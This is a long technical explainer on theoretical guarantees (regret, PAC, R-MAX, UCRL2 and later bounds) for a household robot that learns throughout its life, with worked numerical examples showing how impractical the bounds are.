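# Theoretical guarantees for robots that learn throughout their lives and cannot find the optimal policy

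## Background: learning robots and what an exploration guarantee promises

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a game-playing program or a mobile robot learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour. For some learning algorithms, theorists have proved how well the agent will perform while it is still learning how its surroundings work. These results are called exploration guarantees. The classical ones limit how far the agent falls short of the best possible behaviour. A robot with one body and one uninterrupted working life often fails to meet their conditions. The question is then which weaker guarantees can hold for such a robot, and how useful they would be to its owner.

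### A house as a decision process

Proving anything about a robot that fetches and carries things in a house requires a model of the house, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (the robot is at the kitchen door with a cup in its gripper, and the hall light is off), actions (roll forward, grasp, open the door), the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the current state and action. If a wet gripper drops more cups than a dry one, the state must include whether the gripper is wet for the model to be correct.

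A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. An optimal policy earns the most expected reward in the true world, and Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues note in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that every finite MDP has at least one. When the future has no end, we need a convention for totaling rewards. A common one is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

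Much of the theory, and most of the standard test environments, divide experience into episodes. An episode runs for a limited number of steps, and then something outside the agent returns it to a starting state, which is called a reset. Backgammon players reset the game by setting up the board again. To reset a household robot's environment, somebody would have to carry the robot to its dock, dirty the dishes again and replace anything it had broken. Resets make proofs easier. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, credit Fiechter with the first proof, in 1994, that an agent can learn near-optimal behaviour efficiently, and his agent had an action that returned it to the start. Later algorithms did not need this action.

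A new robot knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) explain that an agent makes poor decisions if it has seen too little of its environment, but gives up reward it could have had if it keeps exploring. The simplest way to explore is to act at random occasionally. Amin and colleagues warn that this can make a robot repeatedly choose the same unsafe action.

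### Two corridors

Suppose two corridors lead from the kitchen to the bedroom, and the robot makes the trip twenty times a day. The left corridor takes 30 seconds on average and the right one 40. People and pets get in the way, so times vary and the robot learns little from a single trip. The optimal policy is always to go left, and each trip through the right corridor takes ten seconds longer on average.

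Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Over T trips, it is R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T, where each Δ is the expected loss on one trip, which is zero seconds in the left corridor and ten in the right. Suppose a robot tries each corridor once and then always takes whichever was quicker. If a dog in the left corridor slowed it down that morning, it will take the right corridor forever. It then loses 200 seconds a day, or about 20 hours a year, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

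A more patient robot retries the corridor that looks slower on trips 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Once its averages correctly show which corridor is faster, roughly √T of its first T trips are slow. It has lost about 100 seconds after 100 trips, or one second per trip, and about 1,000 seconds after 10,000 trips, or a tenth of a second per trip. The total loss keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of trips, so the average loss per trip goes to zero. Theorists call this sublinear regret, and they call an agent that achieves it a no-regret agent.

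The other classical guarantee is PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", which uses a chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ. If ε is five seconds and δ is 5%, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 95%, the robot makes no more than a stated number of trips that are, in expectation, over five seconds slower than the best. That number may grow only polynomially as the problem gets larger or ε and δ get smaller. For MDPs, Strehl and colleagues use a definition that Kakade gave in 2003. A step counts as a mistake if the learning algorithm's expected future reward from the current state is more than ε below that of the optimal policy from the same state. The definition limits the number of mistakes but, as Strehl and colleagues point out, not when they happen or how bad they are, so a robot could still make one in its ninth year.

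Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, describe a limitation of each guarantee. Regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. A total of 1,000 seconds could be a hundred cups that each arrive ten seconds late, or one trip on which the robot gets stuck under the stairs for about 17 minutes. A PAC guarantee does not limit how often the robot makes errors smaller than the tolerance. If the tolerance is raised from five seconds to fifteen, taking the slow corridor no longer counts as a mistake, so the robot may take it for life without violating the guarantee. This happens in practice because many PAC algorithms deliberately stop learning once they have found a policy within the tolerance.

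Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can deliver both promises in every world, at least when the regret is an expected value and the tolerance is small. The corridor example shows why. In the first house, where the right corridor is slower, a robot with a finite PAC bound must eventually stop trying it. Suppose a second house is identical except that the right corridor takes 20 seconds. There is a small chance that repeated obstructions there give the robot the same data as in the first house, so it gives up on the right corridor again. It then loses ten seconds on every later trip, and even a small chance of that makes expected regret grow in proportion to time. To avoid this, the robot has to keep retrying both corridors forever, but in the first house every retry of the slow corridor is a PAC mistake.

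They address this with a criterion called Uniform-PAC, which bounds the number of mistakes at every tolerance simultaneously. It implies an ordinary PAC bound and a high-probability regret bound, but not a bound on expected regret. They prove it for an algorithm that learns in episodes, so the guarantee assumes resets, which a robot in a house does not get.

### What "lifelong" adds

The corridor robot could learn for a month and then stop. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this pattern "train-then-fix" and find it throughout the history of the field. For example, engineers trained the Go program AlphaGo and the racing agent GT Sophy at length, then froze them before they faced their human opponents. Lifelong, or continual, reinforcement learning has no separate training phase. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and Precup (2023) define it as the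 setting in which the best agents never stop learning. The agent has one stream of experience, and as Bowling and Elelimy (2025) write in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, "All past experience is training, and all future experience is testing."

This means that a guarantee has to count the mistakes a robot makes while learning, even in its first month, because the owner has to live with them. The best policy may also change over time. Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change after deployment, all of which can occur in a home. The robot's own habits can alter the household, as when the family starts to avoid the corridor it always uses. Motors wear and seasons change regardless of what the robot does. The owners change their minds about what they want. The robot also encounters situations that were not in its training data. Mendez Mendez (2023), in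 *Embodied lifelong learning for decision making*, makes much the same argument for a household robot, and adds that the robot itself may move to a new home or get upgraded sensors.

A theorist can model such change as rules that vary with time, or as constant rules with part of the state hidden. Khetarpal and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary. For example, if a corridor gets crowded in the school holidays, the theorist can model its rules as changing, or as fixed but dependent on a date the robot can't observe. The choice affects what one can guarantee, because with fixed rules and a hidden date, an optimal policy still exists in principle, although the robot would have to infer the date from the crowd.

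Not every machine needs to learn for life. Behdin and colleagues cite a checkers program that has provably solved the game and has nothing left to learn. Their argument for never stopping also depends on a reward signal that continues after deployment. Their main examples have such a signal. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system, detects whether programmers accept its suggestions, and the ride company Lyft observes completed rides. A household robot would get less feedback, since hardly anyone will rate every cup it brings.

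Robotics has only begun to study this setting. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots that improve after deployment, earlier humanoid surveys treated learning as something that happens before deployment. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, proposes a cautious middle course of logging what the robot does in service, updating the model offline, testing it on old and new tasks, and releasing the new version only if it passes. Between releases, such a robot runs a fixed policy, and engineers decide what data to collect next. The classical theorems instead concern an agent that changes its behaviour while it works and chooses its own experiments.

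### What a body adds

A code-completion system can make a bad suggestion without doing serious harm. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, argue that robots face a different learning problem. They begin with the fact that an embodied agent exchanges energy with the world, so its actions can have large and lasting effects, and some can end all further learning. The agent often doesn't know in advance which parts of the world are dangerous in this way. Its energy is also limited, so every experiment uses battery charge that could go to useful work.

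Much of learning theory also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, but a robot's are not. A robot that spends the morning in the kitchen collects thousands of nearly identical observations that contain almost no information about the bedroom. Roy and colleagues add that an embodied agent cannot count on its goals and rewards to stay fixed. Their article, which came out of a three-day workshop, is an argument by twenty researchers and reports no experiment of its own, but anyone who has watched a robot outside a laboratory would find these claims hard to dispute.

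Letting the robot make its mistakes in simulation helps up to a point. Roy and colleagues cite OpenAI's robot hand, published in 2020, whose success rate fell by 50% when it moved from the simulator to the real hand, despite extensive and varied simulated training. Simulators have improved since then, but Behdin and colleagues note that friction, mass and sensor delays remain hard to model exactly. A simulator built today also does not reproduce how worn the robot's gearbox will be next year.

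Roy and colleagues also argue that learning theory offers at best statistical guarantees, which describe "aggregate or asymptotic behavior" and give no assurance about any single output of the learned model. They conclude that such guarantees concern robustness, not safety, and that safety needs some structure around the learner. They object that guarantees often assume identical conditions in training and in use. That objection does not apply to regret and PAC bounds, which count the errors an agent makes while it learns and assume instead that the MDP stays the same, but the main point does. If a robot makes ten million decisions a year and 99.999% of them are near-optimal, a hundred are not. Any of those could be as minor as a crooked plate or as dangerous as a mishandled pan of hot oil, and neither kind of bound identifies them in advance.

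### The home robot

An invented home robot makes the numbers easier to judge. It distinguishes 100 places in the house and ten true-or-false facts, such as whether the front door is open or the dishwasher is running. The facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, which gives 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 states, and the robot has 10 actions in each. Its world has a diameter of 1,000, meaning that the fastest policy takes an expected 1,000 steps between the two states that are hardest to connect. The robot makes one decision a second for eight hours a day, or 28,800 decisions a day and about 10.5 million a year.

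Those figures show how little experience a physical robot gathers. There are 1,024,000 combinations of state and action, so the robot would need 36 working days to try each one once, even if it could jump freely between states. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The home robot would take 38 years to make that many decisions.

The home robot is a crude model that understates the difficulty of learning in some ways and overstates it in others. A real house has far more than ten relevant facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of states. A real robot also never observes its state perfectly. But a real house has many regularities. For example, a door opens the same way whether or not the dishwasher is on. Strehl and colleagues point out that an algorithm that exploits such structure can need exponentially less experience, which a bare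 count of states ignores. The model is much more useful for comparing theorems than for predicting what an actual product would do.

Four questions bring out what a guarantee would mean for it.

- Against what comparator? The comparator is the policy or standard against which the guarantee measures the agent. The optimal policy is the most demanding choice. The best policy that fits into the robot's memory is an easier one, and "no regret" against a poor comparator is a poor promise.
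- Scored on whose states? In the corridor example this makes no difference, because every trip starts in the kitchen. But suppose the robot runs its battery flat behind a locked cellar door. From there the optimal policy can do nothing either, so Kakade's count records no further mistakes. Measured against an optimal policy that has lived its own life since the first day, the robot loses reward every second. Bowling and Elelimy defend scoring an agent on the situations it actually meets, since nobody can observe the life it did not lead. They concede that such a score cannot properly rank two agents, because each will have met different situations.
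- Under which assumptions? Common ones are that the rules of the world never change, that the robot sees its full state, and that the world has no traps, sets of states from which the agent cannot return to where it could do well. Some proofs also need resets.
- After how long? If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the home robot can lose at most 10.5 million in a year. A theorem that limits its first-year regret to 20 million is correct, and it is equally correct for a robot that never leaves its dock.

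## R-MAX: near-optimal behaviour after a bounded number of mistakes

A robot that explores by acting at random can take an impractically long time to find a good policy. Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a chain of states. One action in each state leads to the next state, every other action leads back to the start, and only the last step gives a reward. With ten actions per state and a chain of eight steps, a robot acting at random reaches the reward about once in 100 million attempts, and each additional state makes success ten times rarer.

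*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presented an algorithm, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), that avoids this exponential growth without using resets. E3 builds a model of the states it has visited often, then checks whether some policy would quickly reach a state it has not visited often. If so, it follows that policy. Otherwise, it follows the policy that collects the most reward in its model. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) presented a simpler algorithm that avoids this choice by using a single plan both to explore and to collect reward.

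### The algorithm

R-MAX starts with a complete but made-up model of the house. Its inputs are the largest possible reward and a list of the states and actions. It proceeds as follows.

1. Mark every state-action pair as unknown. In the model, each unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that pays the largest reward on every step, forever.
2. Compute the best policy for the model and follow it.
3. After every step, record the reward and the next state for the pair just tried.
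4. When a pair has m records, mark it as known. Replace its imaginary entry with the average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states, then go back to step 2.

If the largest reward is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the imaginary state is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. No real policy can earn more, so the model never underestimates the value of an unknown pair. In the version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, R-MAX also ignores every record of a pair after the m-th, so the model does not change if the gripper wears out later.

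### A house with a staircase

Suppose a house has five states in a row: kitchen, dock, hall, landing and the foot of the stairs. The robot has two actions, left and right, which normally move it one place and give no reward. Going left in the kitchen keeps it there and gives a reward of 0.9 per step, for washing up. Going right on the landing sends it down the stairs, and at the bottom neither action moves it or gives any reward.

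With m = 1, the robot starts at the dock and goes left whenever two actions look equally good. It enters the kitchen on step 1 and discovers the washing-up on step 2. It has now found the optimal policy, which is to stay and wash up for a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90. But it has not yet tried going right in the kitchen, which has a value of 100 in its model, so it leaves. It tries both directions at the dock, in the hall and on the landing, until only the staircase is untried. Returning to the kitchen from the landing takes three steps and is worth 0.99³ × 90, or about 87. The staircase has a value of 100 in the model, so the robot goes down it on step 10.

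R-MAX is designed to behave this way. A penalty for falling would not help, because the robot learns penalties the same way it learns rewards, by trying the action. A larger m leads to more falls. If m = 20 and the owner carries the robot back up each time, it would go down the stairs twenty times before marking the state-action pair as known.

R-MAX leaves an action untried only if the behaviour it already knows is worth more than the value it assumes for that action, discounted by distance. From the kitchen, it would ignore an untried action eleven or more steps away, because 0.99¹¹ × 100 is just under the 90 it can already get. It would try every action closer than that.

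Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that an agent can learn the right action in a state only if it can visit that state often enough to compare the alternatives. They consider their results interesting mainly for worlds in which every state can be reached from every other. A world with a staircase that the robot cannot climb does not meet this condition.

### Why the robot either earns or learns

The proof uses a horizon of H steps, long enough that discounting makes later rewards negligible. With γ = 0.99 and an allowed error ε of 10 (10% of the largest possible value), H is about 230 steps, or just under four minutes.

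Let p be the probability that the robot's current plan reaches an unknown pair within that stretch. The argument, slightly simplified, has three steps.

- In the model, the plan is worth at least as much as the optimal policy is worth in the real house. The model differs from the house mainly by being more generous, and the plan is the best one for the model.
- As long as the robot meets only known pairs, the house and the model behave alike, provided that m is large enough for the recorded frequencies to be accurate. The plan can therefore disappoint only on runs that reach an unknown pair.
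- Even on those runs it loses at most about 100, so its expected loss is at most about 100p.

If p is below 10%, the expected loss is below 10 and the robot is already behaving near-optimally. If p is above 10%, the robot has at least a 10% chance of adding a record for an unknown pair in the next four minutes. The robot cannot tell which case it is in, but R-MAX does not require it to.

The robot cannot keep learning forever, because each of the SA pairs of S states and A actions needs only m records. If every H-step stretch of poor behaviour has a probability of at least ε/V of producing a record, where V is the largest possible value, the robot needs roughly SA × m × V/ε such stretches to collect them all. After that, it behaves near-optimally, except with a small probability δ.

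### The number of mistakes

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition of a mistake that PAC bounds use, and theorists call the number of mistakes the sample complexity of exploration. In symbols, a mistake is a time step t at which

V^A(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε.

Here V* is the value of the optimal policy from the agent's current state s_t, and V^A is the value of continuing to run the learning algorithm from there. The bounds below assume that the rules governing the house stay fixed and that the robot always observes its full state.

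Strehl and colleagues show that R-MAX needs m to be on the order of S·V²/(ε²(1−γ)²). The factor S appears because each state-action pair can lead to any of S next states, and the robot has to estimate the probability of each. With V = 1/(1−γ) and logarithms dropped, the bound on the number of mistakes is S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶).

For the home robot, with its 102,400 states and 10 actions, m is about 10¹¹. At 10.5 million decisions a year, trying one action in one state that many times would take almost 10,000 years. The whole bound is about 10²⁰ steps, or about ten trillion years.

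Later work reduced this bound considerably. Strehl and colleagues also analyse Delayed Q-learning, which stores one value estimate per state-action pair and no transition probabilities. Its bound has one less factor of S but raises other exponents. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, modified R-MAX to use much smaller batches of records and collect a new batch when its estimates have dropped noticeably.

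Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, go further with another optimistic algorithm, a variant of UCRL. If each action has at most two outcomes, and the algorithm knows which two, their upper bound on the number of mistakes is SA/(ε²(1−γ)³). They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so for some worlds no algorithm can do substantially better. Without the two-outcome assumption, their upper bound grows by a factor of S, and they credit Auer with a better one for large state spaces.

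| Bound (constants and logarithms dropped) | Source | Steps for the home robot | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX: S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | Strehl and colleagues | 10²⁰ | 10 trillion |
| Delayed Q-learning: SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | Strehl and colleagues | 10¹⁸ | 97 billion |
| Modified R-MAX: SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | Szita and Szepesvári | 10¹⁶ | 970 million |
| Auer's bound: SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | cited by Lattimore and Hutter | 10¹² | 97,000 |
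| UCRL variant, two outcomes per action: SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | Lattimore and Hutter | 10¹⁰ | 970 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm: SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | Lattimore and Hutter | 10¹⁰ | 970 |

The last figure amounts to 10,000 tries for each of 1,024,000 pairs. Lattimore and Hutter explain the 10,000 with an example. Suppose the robot has found a good position that gives a reward of 1 each second, and has about a 1% chance each second of slipping out of it. A small error in that probability causes an error roughly 1/(1−γ)² = 10,000 times as large in the estimated value of the position. To estimate the value to within 10, the robot must know the probability to within about 0.001, and measuring a 1% event that precisely takes around 10,000 tries. In the worst case, nothing the robot learns about one pair helps with any other, so it has to repeat this for each of the million or so pairs.

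The table leaves out constants, which can matter as much as the exponents. Lower bounds of this kind usually have small constants and often hold only when ε is small. A constant of one hundredth would reduce 970 years to about ten.

Upper bounds tend to overstate the number of samples needed. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settle the order of the bound for an easier problem, in which the learner has a simulator and can sample any state-action pair without travelling there. The order is again SA/(ε²(1−γ)³), times a logarithm. But their theorem has an explicit constant of 37², and with a failure probability of 5% it requires 2.7 × 10¹⁴ samples. Collecting them at the home robot's pace would take 26 million years. A simulator is much faster than a robot, but the formula is still a poor guide for an owner, because it can mean either ten years or 26 million.

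Choosing γ = 0.99 also makes the robot's figures look better. The robot's house has a diameter of 1,000 steps, and a reward 1,000 steps away is discounted to 0.004% of its value, so it has almost no reason to fetch anything from the far end. Raising γ to 0.999, with the error still at 10% of the largest value, multiplies the lower-bound figure by ten.

A robot that works for ten years makes about 105 million decisions, and it could get all of them wrong without exceeding any of the upper bounds in the table.

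### What would make learning faster

Brafman and Tennenholtz anticipated this kind of problem, writing that realistic environments have so many states that a polynomial bound is "not likely to be a useful practical guarantee". There are several ways to defend the theory, each of which requires something from the robot or its designers.

First, the bounds describe the worst possible house. Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, tested an algorithm that uses R-MAX's imaginary state but updates its model after every step, without waiting for m records. In a maze of 50 × 50 squares with four actions, it reached 99.8% of optimal performance after about 31,000 steps and found the goal in all 20 runs. An agent that acted at random 20% of the time never found the goal. For a world of that size, the lower-bound formula with the home robot's discount and tolerance gives 100 million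 steps. The algorithm took about three steps per state-action pair. At that rate, the home robot would need around 110 working days.

That is encouraging, but it applies only if the house resembles the maze, where moves go wrong about one time in ten. The robot cannot check whether it does before starting. The fast version also lacks a proof for the settings that made it fast. On two smaller test problems, Szita and Lőrincz chose the algorithm's degree of optimism by a coarse search instead of using the formula in their theorem. Without a guarantee, an owner would be relying on experience with similar houses, which may well be reasonable.

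The world may also have structure that a plain list of states does not show. In a factored model, each fact about the house depends on only a few others. Suppose that whether the dishwasher is running depends only on whether it was running before, where the robot is and what the robot does, and that the same holds for the other nine facts. These facts then require 10 × 2 × 100 × 10 = 20,000 entries. If the robot's movements depend on its place, its action and one door, they add 2,000 more. The total is 22,000, compared with 1,024,000 for the plain list. At 10,000 tries each, learning takes about 21 years instead of 970, or less if a single step provides data on several facts. An eleventh fact would add 2,000 entries to the factored model but double the plain list.

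However, somebody has to know these dependencies. The overview *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* lists exploration in factored worlds as possible given the factoring and the ability to solve a hard computational problem. If the designer forgets that a wet gripper drops more cups, the robot will average over wet and dry and become confident in a drop rate that is wrong for both. Linear models save even more, since a few coefficients can replace the whole table, but they require the next state to be close to a linear function of the current state and action. The motion of an arm may meet this condition, but a door that is either locked or open does not.

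Lattimore and Hutter's two-outcome assumption also imposes structure, and it is plausible for a grasp that either succeeds or fails. It no longer holds when other people live in the house, because any of them can open a door or start the dishwasher while the robot rolls forward.

Learning can also take fewer samples when states are easy to reach from one another. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) replaces one factor of 1/(1−γ) in the sample bound with the span, which measures how much the starting state affects long-run total reward. But the result assumes that the learner has a simulator and that the span is at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here. The home robot's diameter guarantees only that its span is at most 1,000, so the second condition may not hold.

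Prior knowledge from engineers, simulation or earlier tasks can replace the value of 100 given to every state-action pair. Strehl and colleagues let the designer supply an upper estimate of each pair's value. With high probability, R-MAX then never tries an action whose estimate is more than ε below the state's true optimal value. In the five-state house, an engineer can keep the robot off the staircase by setting its value to zero.

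Even perfect estimates leave at least one action to test in every state, so for the home robot they reduce the number of state-action pairs to test by at most a factor of ten, though a lower ceiling on the values can improve the bound further. Delayed Q-learning gains more from good estimates, because its bound depends on the total amount by which they exceed the true values. With either algorithm, the estimates must never be lower than the true values. If an engineer undervalues a shortcut, the robot may never try it, and the proof no longer applies. The estimates also steer the robot away only from dangers the engineer thought of, such as the staircase. Any other danger keeps its value of 100, so the robot will try it.

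## UCRL2: bounded regret over one life without resets

R-MAX's guarantee discounts future rewards and judges the robot only from the states its own mistakes have led to. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves a guarantee without either limitation for an algorithm called UCRL2. A reward in the ninth year counts as much as one today, and the robot is compared with an optimal policy that has followed its own course in the house since the first day. The robot gets no resets, and the guarantee holds only if it can recover from anything it does there.

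### Average reward and diameter

Without discounting, the total reward of an endless life is usually infinite, so Jaksch and colleagues compare policies by their average reward per step:

ρ = lim (1/T) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] as T goes to infinity.

The regret after T steps is Tρ* − (r₁ + … + r_T), where ρ* is the highest average reward per step that any policy achieves and r_t is the reward at step t. Suppose the best policy in the house earns 0.6 per step. A robot that collects a total reward of 5 million in its first year of 10.5 million steps then has a regret of about 1.3 million.

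The guarantee depends on the diameter D, the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. For the home robot, D is 1,000 steps, or nearly 17 minutes. Theorists call an MDP with a finite diameter "communicating", because for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The five-state house with the staircase is not communicating.

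Jaksch and colleagues argue that interesting regret bounds seem to need a finite diameter D. A robot that tries a poor action may land in a bad part of the house and need up to D steps to get back to a good one. A finite diameter also makes ρ* the same from every starting state.

### The algorithm

UCRL2 works in phases. Jaksch and colleagues call them episodes, but the robot is not reset to a starting state between them.

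1. For every state-action pair, compute the average reward so far and the observed frequencies of the next states.
2. Put a confidence interval around each estimate. After N tries of a pair, the true mean reward may differ from the average by √(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N), and the true transition probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by a total of √(14 S log(2At/δ) / N). Here t is the current step and δ the accepted probability of failure.
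3. Among all the models that fit inside the intervals, find the one in which some policy earns the highest average reward, and compute that policy.
4. Follow the policy until the robot has tried some pair as often during this phase as in its whole life before it. Then start a new phase.

Infinitely many models fit in step 3, but the most favourable one is easy to construct. For each state-action pair, UCRL2 moves as much probability as the interval allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. Suppose a door has opened on 80 of 100 tries and the interval allows a total change of 0.2. The optimistic model adds 0.1 to the probability that the door opens and subtracts 0.1 from the probability that it stays shut, so the door opens 90% of the time.

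R-MAX marks a state-action pair as known after m records. UCRL2 reduces its optimism gradually, and the robot keeps using new records throughout its life.

In a world as large as the home robot's, the confidence interval shrinks extremely slowly. Two sets of probabilities can differ by a total of at most 2, so the interval rules out nothing until its width falls below 2. With δ at 5%, the robot would need to try a single state-action pair nearly eight million times in its first year to reach that point. It makes 10.5 million decisions that year and has 1,024,000 pairs to learn about. In the optimistic model, almost every action could therefore lead straight to the best state in the house, and the robot would use almost nothing it had learned about getting around when it planned.

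### Where the diameter enters the proof

With high probability, the true model of the house lies within the intervals. The optimistic model then predicts an average reward of at least roughly ρ*, so the robot's regret is at most the amount by which this model's predicted reward exceeds what the robot actually receives by following the policy.

Part of the overstatement comes from predicting the wrong next state, and how much this adds depends on how far the values of two states can differ. They can differ by at most D. If D is 1,000, a robot in the cellar can reach the kitchen in an expected 1,000 steps or fewer, miss at most 1,000 in reward on the way, and then carry on as if it had started there. The cellar's value is therefore at most 1,000 below the kitchen's. The argument also holds in the optimistic model, because the intervals allow every move that is possible in the true house.

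A step that uses a pair with N earlier tries thus loses at most about D × √(S/N), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over N tries of one pair, the sum 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is about 2√N. The total over all SA pairs is largest when the robot spreads its T steps evenly among them, which gives about 2√(SAT). Multiplying by D√S gives a bound of order DS√(AT). UCRL2 updates the policy only when a count doubles, so the robot may act on as little as half the available data, but this changes only the constant.

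The exact theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for any starting state and any T above 1:

regret ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

The average loss per step therefore goes to zero roughly as 1/√T. Jaksch and colleagues note that the PAC bounds for E3 and R-MAX translate into regret of order T^(2/3) at best.

### A house that is hard for every algorithm

The proof of the lower bound uses an artificial world made of many copies of a two-state MDP. One state gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. Most actions switch between them with probability 4/D, which is 0.4% for a diameter D of 1,000. Only one copy has an action that is slightly more likely to lead to the state with reward 1. The robot has to find that action among all the others, and each test takes a long time because switches are rare.

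The theorem covers worlds with S states, A actions and diameter D, where S and A are at least 10 and D is at least 20 log_A S. For every algorithm and every number of steps T ≥ DSA, there is such a world in which the algorithm's expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT).

The proof as printed supports at most about a quarter of the constant in the theorem. Its last line has 0.015 in front of √(D′kA′T), where D′ is a quarter of the diameter, k is half the number of states and A′ is less than half the number of actions. This doesn't affect the order, √(DSAT).

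### The home robot's regret

A regret bound of √(DSAT), with a constant of 1 and no logarithms, would be stronger than anything UCRL2 guarantees. It would limit the average loss per step to √(DSA/T). With D = 1,000, S = 102,400 and A = 10, that limit falls to 0.1 after about 10¹¹ steps, or some 9,700 working years. For the first 97 of those years, the bound exceeds the number of steps, so even a robot that earned no reward would satisfy it.

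UCRL2's own bound takes far longer to guarantee a small average loss. With δ at 5%, the bound on the first year's regret is 156 trillion, though the robot could lose at most 10.5 million in that year. The number of steps that Jaksch and colleagues give for reaching an average loss of 0.1 is about 10²⁴, or more than 100 quadrillion working years.

The robot could still learn faster than this. The lower bound applies only from T = DSA onward, which the robot reaches in its 98th year, and even with the printed constant it then forces an average loss of 0.015 per step. It also concerns a world designed to be difficult. An algorithm that did well in an ordinary house within a month would contradict neither theorem, but UCRL2 does not guarantee such performance.

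### Better bounds, and when they start to apply

Later work mostly replaces the diameter with the span, the largest difference that the starting state makes to long-run total reward. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) shows that the span never exceeds the diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and can be much smaller. Suppose the diameter is 1,000 only because somebody has to unlock the storeroom before the robot can get in. If the robot can reach the most valuable state from anywhere within 50 steps, the span is at most 50. The ideal formula then gives about 490 years instead of 9,700.

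*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) presented PMEVI-DT, the first algorithm to achieve regret of order √(span × SAT) with manageable computation and without knowing the span in advance. Its regret bound has a second term that grows slightly more slowly with time than the first, but much faster with the size of the world. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives a formula for how long it takes for this second term to stop mattering, which comes to about 10²⁵⁰ steps for the home robot with a span of 1,000.

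Zamir and colleagues greatly reduce this waiting time. Their bounds also adapt to the house, so regret almost stops growing if every action has a fixed result. The table shows what these results guarantee for the home robot if its span equals its diameter.

| Bound (constants and logarithms dropped) | Steps until the average loss is 0.1 | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2: DS√(AT) | 10¹⁹ | 1 trillion |
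| PMEVI-DT: √(span·SAT) + span·S^2.5·A^1.5·T^0.45 | 6 × 10³² | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 bound, span unknown: √(span·SAT) once T exceeds span²·S³A | 10²² | 1 quadrillion |
| 2026 bound, span known: √(span·SAT) + span·S²A | 10¹⁵ | 100 million |
| 2026 bound, span known, every action has a fixed result: span·SA | 10¹⁰ | 970 |
| Ideal formula: √(DSAT) | 10¹¹ | 9,700 |

PMEVI-DT's regret bound grows at the optimal rate, but it is a weaker guarantee for this robot than UCRL2's bound, because the optimal rate only becomes an advantage long after the robot has worn out.

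Knowing the span helps a great deal, and no algorithm can fully make up for not knowing it. Zamir and colleagues prove that, without this knowledge, the extra terms cannot fall below the order of span²·SA. For the home robot that is 10¹², as much reward as it could lose by earning nothing for 97,000 years. An engineer who can vouch that the robot is never more than 1,000 steps' worth of reward from its best position therefore gives it knowledge that it could gain for itself only by losing a great deal of reward.

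### States that the robot cannot reach

All of the figures for UCRL2 depend on the robot being able to reach every state on its list. The home robot's list contains every combination of 100 places and ten true-or-false facts. If one fact is that the dishwasher is running and another is that its door is open, the states where both are true may never occur. These make up a quarter of the list, or 25,600 states. If they never do occur, the diameter is infinite and the regret bound guarantees nothing.

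Unreachable states also make UCRL2 behave badly. It has no data on the running dishwasher with the open door, so its model gives that state a reward of 1 per step forever. The confidence intervals always allow a small probability of reaching it. Since average reward ignores delay, even a one-in-a-million chance per step makes the model's average reward 1. The robot therefore keeps trying actions that could lead there in the model, and its regret grows in proportion to time. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that designers routinely create unreachable states. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the usual grid of positions and speeds includes combinations that the car cannot physically reach.

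Bartlett and Tewari designed REGAL for weakly communicating MDPs. Such an MDP has a set of states that are all reachable from one another, plus states that the robot eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Being in its delivery box is one of these temporary states, if the owner always unpacks the robot. REGAL chooses its optimistic model by maximising the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the span.

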